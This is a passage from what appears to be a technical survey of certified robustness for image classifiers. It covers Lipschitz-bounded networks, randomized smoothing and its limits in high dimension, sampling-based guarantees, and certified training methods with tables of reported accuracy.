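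*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changes the training step instead. Its optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A, which keeps the matrix orthogonal. In large models each step is small, so the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … approximate exp(A) accurately enough. Once per pass through the training data, the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

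LipNeXt also avoids ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves length only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that the guarantee then depends on numerical accuracy throughout the pipeline.

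### Certified accuracy up to two billion parameters

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 design that uses Fourier transforms. The last three columns give certified accuracy, in percent, at three ℓ2 radii.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
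| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, extra images | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

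On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt improved ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. The 512-million-parameter network trained on additional images from a generative model, so its higher figures reflect more data as well as more parameters.

On ImageNet, they trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. LiResNet (2023) is an earlier network in the same family. Each cell gives accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

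| Network | Parameters | Trained for 36/255 | Trained for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6, 35.0 | 18.8, 14.2 |
| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 52.3, 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9, 40.3 | 40.2, 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0, 41.2 | 41.0, 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues report gains over earlier work of 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at radius 36/255. The 8-point gain is over a network with about one-fortieth as many parameters as theirs. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt with two billion parameters is only half a point ahead of BRONet with 86 million, although BRONet had extra training images and LipNeXt did not.

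Experiments on 400 of the ImageNet classes measured certified accuracy at radius 1. Each doubling of the parameter count through greater width added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, and accuracy reached 30.0% at a billion parameters. Increasing the depth from 8 layers to 64 raised accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, and it was 26.8% with 128 layers. In an unconstrained network, the product of norms would normally have become extremely large long before 128 layers.

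### How large a change 36/255 allows

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1 and one grey level is 1/255, so a radius of 36/255 is a Euclidean length of 36 grey levels. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 36/√3,072, or about 0.65 of a level.

The ball limits only the total length of the change, so the certificate covers every way an attacker could distribute it across the image. The same radius allows a change of 36 levels to one colour value, 18 levels to each of four, or one level to each of 1,296. The most damaging change is usually larger at the pixels to which the network is most sensitive.

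Spread evenly over ImageNet's 150,528 values, an L2 radius of 1 (255 levels) changes each value by 0.66 of a level, almost the same as the much smaller radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

The √d relation also allows a rough comparison with the ℓ∞ results. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.95/255. The largest LipNeXt reaches 55.8% certified accuracy at that ℓ2 radius, with one run per image. The narrower CIFAR-10 classifier described at the start reached 66.04% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with a verifier allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. That classifier was trained to be verifiable under ℓ∞ changes and LipNeXt under ℓ2 changes, so the ten-point gap reflects differences in training as well as in verification method.

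### Transformers

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its scores are products of queries and keys, so doubling the input quadruples them, and the output can become arbitrarily sensitive as the input grows. Layer normalisation causes a similar problem when the standard deviation is close to zero.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed layer normalisation, limited the size of the word vectors and scaled down the attention scores. They also limited the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. In place of the usual residual connection, x + block(x), each of the N layers computes

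(N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · block(x).

If the block has a constant of at most 1, so does this weighted average, and depth does no harm.

Small networks lose little accuracy when held to tight Lipschitz bounds. Two simple CIFAR-10 classifiers reached about 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. A two-million-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time with a bound below 2.

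The result was very different for a transformer with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. The bounds in the table use the largest root-mean-square size among the token vectors.

| Transformer | Bound on L | Next-token accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
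| Weight norms up to 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

With weight norms of 16, the bound for one feed-forward block is 16 × 16/1.13, or about 227, so the weighted average no longer prevents compounding. The bounds for attention also grow with the size of its input vectors. Even a margin of 1,000 would give a certified radius of around 10^−261. Converting between norms might change this by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but at ordinary numerical precision, a ball that small around a typical word vector would still contain no other vector that a computer could store.

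The network's true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the bound of 10^264. Newhouse and colleagues combined simple bounds for the separate parts of the network and left tighter methods such as LipSDP to later work. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160, compared with a maximum of 148,480 in the ordinary model. They take this as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case. But the size of activations does not measure sensitivity, so the experiment does not show how far the bound exceeds the true constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

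## Randomized smoothing and other sampling-based guarantees

A Lipschitz certificate requires a network with a small Lipschitz constant, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing avoids this requirement by certifying a different classifier, built by averaging the original classifier's predictions over random noise added to the input. The averaging makes the new classifier's class probabilities change slowly with the input, even if the original's predictions change abruptly.

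### From noise to a radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when random noise is added to x. The noise in each coordinate is independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f chooses class y with probability p > 1/2, then g returns y at every point within an ℓ2 distance of

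σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The radius is 1.28σ for p = 0.9 and 2.33σ for p = 0.99.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would make g easiest to fool. Moving the input by a vector δ of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and g keeps its answer if f still chooses y for more than half of the cloud. Since p is the only known fact about f, the proof has to assume that this move costs y as much probability as possible. That happens when f chooses y on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The move brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by r, so the probability of y falls to

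Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which exceeds 1/2 as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p). Only the noise along δ matters here, and its standard deviation is σ in any number of dimensions, so d does not appear in the formula.

For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as a guess for y. They then draw 100,000 fresh copies, count how many f assigns to y, and compute a lower confidence limit for p. This limit exceeds the true p with probability at most α. If the limit is above 1/2, they use it in place of p in the formula. Otherwise they abstain. For example, if σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the limit is about 0.989 and the certified radius is about 1.1.

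Randomized smoothing only needs to run f, so it works for any architecture and needs no access to the weights. It takes little more memory than running the network normally, whereas linear bounds for VGG-16 can require terabytes of coefficients. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that smoothing changes only what happens before the input layer and after the output layer, and that many copies can run in parallel.

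### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to g and gives no guarantee for f. For example, suppose f takes one variable and chooses class B between −0.6 and 0.6 and class A everywhere else, and σ = 1. At x = 0, f chooses B, but it assigns a noisy copy to class A with probability 0.55, so g chooses A. The probability of B is highest at x = 0, so g chooses A at every other x too. The true radius of g is therefore infinite, but the formula certifies only 0.12, because the smoothed version of a different f with the same p could change its answer just beyond that distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that no method that uses only p can certify a larger radius.

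The guarantee is also statistical. With α = 0.001, each image has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a radius that is too large because of unlucky noise samples. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects certified accuracy for these errors. For a result of 49% on 500 ImageNet photographs, the correction is about one percentage point.

A deployed system must also sample to make its predictions. With 100 copies per photograph and σ = 0.25, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of the test images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause more abstentions by moving the input to just inside the edge of the certified ball, where the probability of y may be barely above one half. The ideal classifier g would still return y, but a program working from a finite sample might often abstain.

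### How many samples a larger radius takes

If all n noisy copies receive the same class, the lower limit for p is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this limit is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, the largest that 100,000 copies can certify at this α. The table gives the number of copies needed for other radii and the time they would take at the speed Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet, 110 seconds for 100,000 copies.

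| Radius | Copies that must all agree | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 0.04 seconds |
| 2σ | 300 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3σ | 5,100 | 6 seconds |
| 4σ | 220,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5σ | 24 million | 7 hours |
| 6σ | 7 billion | 3 months |
| 7.6σ | 5 × 10^14 | 19,000 years |

The radius in the last row is twice the largest that 100,000 copies can certify. Faster processors would shorten the times but not change how they grow with the radius, because that growth comes from the thin tails of the normal distribution.

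In practice, certifying a larger radius requires raising σ, which makes the images harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, each colour value of a photograph typically changes by 128 of the 256 grey levels. The noise vector's length is about σ√d, or 194 for ImageNet, which is around 100 times the largest radius that this noise level can certify. Clean photographs are nothing like these inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy ones.

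### Results on ImageNet, and denoising

The table shows their results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The last column gives the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify, and all other entries except σ are percentages.

| σ | Accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 2 | Certified at 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
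| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 | 3.8 |

Each increase in σ extends the certificates to larger radii but lowers accuracy at small radii. The figures come from 500 photographs, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

At radius 1, the smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 still has a higher certified accuracy (37%) than the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt (22.4%). On CIFAR-10 the two methods perform about equally well, with smoothing certifying 61% of the images at radius 0.25 and the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt certifying 59.2% at 0.28. LipNeXt avoids the computation and uncertainty that sampling involves.

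Much of the later progress on ImageNet came from better base classifiers. In 2020 Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any f, so it also covers this combination. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise step by step, so they are already trained to denoise. The method picks the step whose noise level matches σ, removes the noise in a single pass, and passes the result to a standard classifier. Without any retraining, it certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points more than the previous best method.

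Denoising raises p for a given σ, but it cannot raise the limit of 3.8σ. Each noisy copy must also pass through two large networks instead of one.

### Why ℓ∞ guarantees shrink with dimension

At σ = 0.5, the largest certifiable ℓ2 radius is 1.9. Dividing by √d ≈ 388 for ImageNet gives an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.25/255. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms better, but three papers from 2020 found severe limits for ℓ∞. Two of them state their results for every ℓq norm with q > 2. The ℓq norm of a change is the q-th root of the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, each raised to the power q.

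Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is drawn independently for each coordinate from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that if only the top two class probabilities are known, the largest certifiable ℓq radius shrinks at least as fast as

σ / d^(1/2 − 1/q)

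as d grows and σ and the probabilities stay fixed. For ℓ∞ the divisor is √d. For ℓ2 it is 1, so that norm escapes the limit.

Their proof uses a classifier that compares the sum of all the coordinates with a threshold. Changing every coordinate by ε moves the sum by εd, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, so changing each coordinate by a few times σ/√d is enough to alter the smoothed answer. Other distributions cannot improve much on Gaussian noise. With two classes and p = 0.99, the theorem limits them to at most three times its certified ℓ∞ radius. Some, such as uniform noise within a box, are far worse. With that noise and σ = 0.5, even the ℓ2 radius on ImageNet is below 0.005.

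The noise in one coordinate might instead depend on the noise in others. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution at all. They require that, for every possible base classifier, g keeps its answer within a distance ε whenever its top class leads the next by more than γ in probability. For ℓ∞, they prove that the average variance of the noise per coordinate must then be at least

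ε²d(1 − γ)/(800γ²).

For ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.5, this means typical noise of at least 22 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 155 on ImageNet. Gaussian smoothing, with its radius divided by √d, would need about 4,600 levels on ImageNet, or 18 times the full brightness range. Blum and colleagues call this conversion almost optimal because it has the right dependence on d, but they did not try to make the constant 800 tight. A better noise distribution might therefore exist within the factor of 30 between 155 and 4,600. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, their smoothed classifier achieved the best published result at the time, but they concluded that 70% certified accuracy might be hard to reach even at this small radius.

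*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives geometric limits on smoothing by treating it as a map that assigns a probability distribution to every input. Inputs within the certified radius of each other need similar distributions, but images of different classes need distributions that a classifier can tell apart. In high dimension these requirements conflict for ℓ∞, while Gaussian smoothing gives ℓ2 guarantees that do not depend on the dimension d.

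### Higher resolution, second samples and subspaces

Kumar and colleagues' theorem compares different dimensions at the same σ, but larger images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an image whose width and height both double. Averaging each square of four pixels returns the image to its original size and halves the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier that handles noise σ on the small image can therefore handle 2σ on the large one with the same p, so its ℓ2 radius doubles. Because d quadruples, √d also doubles, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

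This agrees with Blum and colleagues' result that the variance of the noise has to grow in proportion to d. Larger images can tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels mostly repeat the same information. At best, though, this keeps the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking, and published classifiers fall short of that. ImageNet photographs have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so σ could in principle be seven times as large. But at σ = 1, accuracy was no higher on ImageNet (44%) than on CIFAR-10 (47%), although ImageNet is a harder task, with 1,000 classes instead of ten. At the same σ and p, the ℓ∞ radius on ImageNet is a seventh of that on CIFAR-10.

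Some papers also describe a dimension problem for ℓ2. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius of 5/√d times a typical length of the noise vector, and concludes that the radius shrinks as d grows. But for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that length grows as σ√d, so the bound stays at about 5σ, close to the limit that sampling imposes anyway. The paper's method splits an image into two smaller ones and smooths each separately.

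Another way to certify more is to collect more information about f than a single probability. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also estimates how often f outputs y under a second noise distribution. Suppose p is 0.9 at σ = 0.5. If f had the flat boundary from the proof, it would output y with probability 0.995 at σ = 0.25. If sampling gives 0.9999 instead, f cannot have that boundary, and the true radius may be larger than the formula gives. The paper proves that the ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d if f is almost always right within a large enough part of the noise cloud. That growth would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant, as in the resolution argument, but not every classifier meets this condition.

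In 2023, Samuel Pfrommer and colleagues proposed smoothing in a subspace. Their method projects each image onto a few directions that capture most of the variation in the data, and adds the noise there. The projection removes any part of a perturbation in the other directions, so the certified region is unbounded in those directions. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the region's volume was many orders of magnitude larger than that of earlier certificates.

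A region with a large volume can still have a small ℓ∞ radius. Brightening every pixel by ε changes the image by ε√d in ℓ2 norm, the most that an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε allows. Any subspace that preserves an image's overall brightness preserves this change in full, so converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius still requires dividing by √d.

### Probabilities over random perturbations

Smoothing uses random samples to certify g against every perturbation in a ball. Other methods leave the network as it is and estimate how often random perturbations make it fail. If n independent random points from a region all satisfy a property, then with confidence 1 − δ at least a share R of the region satisfies it, where

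n = ln δ / ln R.

The calculation is the same as α^(1/n) in smoothing, so 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence again give R = 0.99993. In smoothing, the theorem about Gaussian noise turns this number into a radius for g, but here it means only that up to 0.007% of the region may violate the property.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to find regions of inputs where a network behaves as required. The program trains decision trees on sampled inputs to propose boxes, draws n new points in each box, and discards the box if any point fails. n does not depend on the dimension. But the confidence applies to each box separately, so a search through thousands of boxes could accept some bad ones.

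The verification tool NNV offers conformal prediction for networks too large for its exact methods. This gives a similar guarantee about outputs. The tool runs the network on random perturbations and gives each output a score, such as its distance from a predicted value. If the perturbations are independent and come from the same distribution, the score of a new perturbation exceeds the largest of m earlier scores with probability at most 1/(m + 1). With 9,999 earlier scores, this bound is one in 10,000. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the network, only the ability to run it.

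These guarantees suit random disturbances, such as sensor noise, provided the samples follow the same distribution as the disturbance. They do not rule out a perturbation that an attacker chooses. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, distinguish between showing that no neighbour of an input is adversarial and showing that at most a given share are. They note that even an MNIST image can have more than 10^200 neighbours, so an adversarial share of 10^−20 would still mean more than 10^180 adversarial examples.

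An attacker can lower a linear classifier's margin far more than random changes of the same maximum size typically do. Suppose the classifier has 3,072 inputs with independent, normally distributed weights, and every input can change by up to 8/255. If the changes are random and uniform, their effects mostly cancel, and the resulting change in the margin has standard deviation s. An attacker can choose the sign of every change so that the effects add up, which lowers the margin by about 77s. If the margin is 10s, fewer than one random change in 10^20 alters the classification, so 100,000 samples would almost certainly find no failure. The attacker needs only 10/77 of the permitted change, or about one grey level per colour value.

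The same effect matters when a verifier uses sampled estimates instead of proved limits. In 2025 work on linear bounds, Marzari and colleagues estimate each hidden neuron's range from random inputs and pass these ranges to CROWN and similar methods. They report radii up to 3.62 times those of worst-case verifiers, with at least 99% confidence. They acknowledge that the basic sampling formula limits how many points fall outside an estimated range, but not how far outside they fall. They limit this distance with extreme value theory, which estimates a true extreme from the largest values in a sample.

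In high dimension, this estimate must extrapolate far beyond the sampled values. For a first-layer neuron with 3,072 inputs and random weights like those above, the largest of 100,000 random values is about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, while the true maximum is about 77 standard deviations above it, so the sampled range covers only about 6% of the true range. Trained weights may behave differently, but a radius computed from such sampled ranges could still include perturbations that change the network's answer.

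## Training networks to be certifiable, and the accuracy it costs

Certified training optimizes a network so that simple bounds are tight enough to prove that the network itself is robust in the worst case. Sampling methods instead avoid loose bounds by certifying a different classifier or by giving up the worst-case guarantee.

Ordinary training does nothing to keep bounds tight. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small digit classifiers in the usual way, each to about 99.4% accuracy. α,β-CROWN certified 82% of the images on average at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.006, but only 22% at 0.008. Networks trained for certification can be certified on 94% of images at a radius of 0.3.

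Training a network on attacks does not make it certifiable. De Palma (2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD attacks at a radius of 2/255. It withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 73.3% of the test images. A verifier given up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

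### Training on a worst-case bound

The usual training loss for a classifier is

log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

where mᵢ is the lead of the correct class over class i. Certified training replaces each mᵢ with a proved lower bound over the whole perturbation set. The loss falls as the leads grow, so the result is an upper bound on the loss that any permitted change could cause. With interval bounds, a training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one.

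Training with this loss pulls weights towards zero, because each weight widens the interval box in proportion to its size. It also tends to push the ranges of unstable neurons below zero, because an inactive neuron passes on no width.

A linear example shows why this can reduce accuracy. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let each of 3,072 inputs equal 0.01y plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.25. One input reveals almost nothing, but the sign of their sum gives the right label 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change every input by 8/255, or 0.031, can more than cancel the signal in each of them, and the sum is then almost always wrong. The worst-case lead of a classifier with weights w is

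y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁,

so an input earns a nonzero weight only if its average signal is larger than ε. Here none does, and certified training leaves every weight at zero.

The bound in this example is exact, so the lost accuracy comes from real fragility. In a deeper network, interval bounds overstate what an attacker can do, so training may discard features that are actually robust. Training usually starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually, so that a large loss doesn't disrupt early training. In De Palma's CIFAR-10 experiments, this increase took 80 passes through the data.

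### Mixing attacks with intervals

The most successful recent methods combine attacks, which underestimate the worst-case loss, with interval bounds, which overestimate it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) describe three of these methods in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

SABR runs an attack and then computes interval bounds on a small box around the point the attack found, instead of on the whole ball. In De Palma's CIFAR-10 experiments, the small box's radius was 1% of the ball's when the ball's radius was 2/255, and 70% when it was 8/255. In 3,072 dimensions, even a box with 70% of the ball's radius fills only about 10^−476 of its volume.

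TAPS divides the network into two parts. It computes interval bounds through the first part, then runs an attack inside the resulting box of hidden values to train the second. The attack underestimates the worst-case loss, which offsets some of the overestimate from the intervals.

MTL-IBP adds the two losses together:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

De Palma used α = 0.004 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so a very small share of the interval loss is enough to make the network certifiable at the smaller radius.

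None of these mixed losses is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that a network is robust. Verification happens after training, usually by branch and bound, which can certify networks for which interval bounds alone are too loose. Melis and colleagues varied α in a similar loss on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, clean and attacked accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

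### Why looser bounds can train better

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that training with tighter bounds produced worse networks, even though tighter bounds prove more about a fixed network. They trained the same networks with five kinds of bound and certified each network with the bound used to train it. The tightness score in the table summarises how much each bound certifies, across many radii, on one digit classifier trained in the ordinary way.

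| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST at 0.3 | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Intervals for unstable neurons only | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN with interval limits | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

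Jovanović and colleagues prove that if training always found the best weights, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse than a looser one. When a tighter bound does do worse, the problem must therefore lie in the search for weights. They attribute it to two properties, shown in the middle columns.

A bound is discontinuous if a tiny change in a weight can make it jump. CROWN often uses a slope of 0 or 1 for the lower line of an unstable neuron, depending on whether the neuron's input range extends further below zero or above it. An example is the function ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x between −1 and 1. For w just below zero, CROWN uses slope 0 and the lower bound is 1. For w just above zero, it uses slope 1 and the bound drops to about 0. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which doesn't reflect the jump.

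Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When only the first layer's weights move along a line, interval bounds are piecewise linear. Zonotopes and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), where u and l are a neuron's upper and lower bounds and depend on the weights, and each later layer combines many such ratios. For a network with five affine layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 5.4 billion. The actual degree may be far lower, but such functions can have many poor local optima.

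The table alone cannot separate the effects of these properties from those of other differences between the bounds, but a further experiment comes closer. Jovanović and colleagues loosened interval bounds by up to a fixed amount before every ReLU. One version did this smoothly, while others had artificial jumps and were strictly tighter than the smooth one. With a maximum loosening of 1, the smooth version still reached 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. A version with few jumps benefited from its tighter bounds and reached 81.8%. The version with the most jumps reached only 57.0%, because the harm from the jumps outweighed the benefit of tightness.

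They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and no repaired bound beat intervals. Combining bounds during training can work better. Stefan Balauca and colleagues later reported that smoothing the loss makes it possible to train with tight relaxations, which supports the view that the obstacle is optimisation.

### Current results

The table gives the newest figures for ReLU networks, in percent. Attacked accuracy is the share of images that a network still labels correctly under AutoAttack. The last column gives clean and certified accuracy for training on intervals alone. Downscaled ImageNet is ImageNet with its photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

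| Dataset | Inputs | Classes | Radius | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Intervals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 0.1 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 98.87, 98.26 |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 0.3 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 | 98.54, 93.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 67.49, 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 48.51, 35.28 |
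| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 200 | 1/255 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 26.77, 19.82 |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 12,288 | 1,000 | 1/255 | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 | 15.96, 6.13 |

The clean, attacked and certified figures for downscaled ImageNet are De Palma's averages over six runs, and those for the other datasets come from single networks trained by Melis and colleagues. The results for intervals alone come from earlier work by Sven Gowal and colleagues (downscaled ImageNet) and Yuhao Mao and colleagues (the other datasets). De Palma notes that researchers in this field usually tune their settings on the evaluation images, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

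At the two larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, mixed training hardly improves certified accuracy over training with intervals alone, although it raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by five percentage points. At small radii on photographs, it improves both certified and clean accuracy considerably.

Certified accuracy falls as the number of inputs rises, but the table does not show that dimension is the cause, because the datasets also differ in difficulty and number of classes. De Palma's method certifies 27.6% of the images on TinyImageNet and 14.1% on downscaled ImageNet, although both have the same number of inputs and the same radius. Dimension cannot explain that difference, or the fall from 65% to 36% on CIFAR-10, where only the radius changes.

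### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

The networks in the table were trained partly by knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teachers had been trained on attacks, so they were more accurate than any certifiable network but almost impossible to certify.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a measure of how far the student's class probabilities on an attacked image differ from the teacher's on the clean image. The usual loss keeps falling as the correct class's score moves further ahead of the others, but this one is smallest at a finite lead, where the student matches the teacher. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and another class 0.05, the student's target lead over that class is ln 18, or about 2.9. A finite target may help because larger leads tend to require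 larger weights, which loosen the intervals.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, instead compares the values just before the last layer, and includes interval bounds on the student's values. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. On downscaled ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy from 26.4% to 28.6% and certified accuracy from 13.6% to 14.1%.

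Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT and CC-Dist using the same teachers, training code and verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier certified 65.2% of the images for AD-CERT and 59.8% for CC-Dist. AD-CERT's real advantage is smaller than this 5.4-point gap, since De Palma's own CC-Dist network had reached 64.6%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have narrowed the gap. In the best published results for each method, AD-CERT leads by half a point in certified accuracy and trails by 2.3 points in clean accuracy.

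The teacher's own robustness may account for only part of the benefit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.9% of the images with an attack-trained teacher and 35.4% with an ordinary one, while a related method without a teacher certified 34.8%. These are single runs, and differences this small could come from chance.

### How much depends on the random seed

A random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training images. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars, varying only the seed within each group. They stopped training each network when it reached a set accuracy, then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes for each of 100 test images at each radius.

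| Dataset | Radius | Average certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Ordinary accuracy varied by only 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.2 on the frost images. Le and Cao point out that the standard deviation of 28.9 points is larger than the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals.

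The comparison is not like for like, because Le and Cao did not train their networks to be certifiable. They also measured at radii where the average falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in radius, so a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference in radius of only about 0.001, or one-seventh.

Certified training gives much steadier results. De Palma's 95% confidence intervals for the certified accuracy of CC-Dist extended at most half a percentage point either side of the average. But the gains from new methods are now small enough for the random seed to matter. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues report 35.78 ± 0.15% for AD-CERT and 35.05 ± 0.90% for MTL-IBP over three seeds, so the difference between the averages is smaller than MTL-IBP's spread.

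Le and Cao also tested whether seeds that did well on some images did well on others. They split the 100 images in half and compared how the ten networks ranked on each half. The correlation between the rankings was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the frost images. Chance may explain some of the low correlation, because there were only ten networks and 50 images in each half.

### Loose proofs or fragile networks

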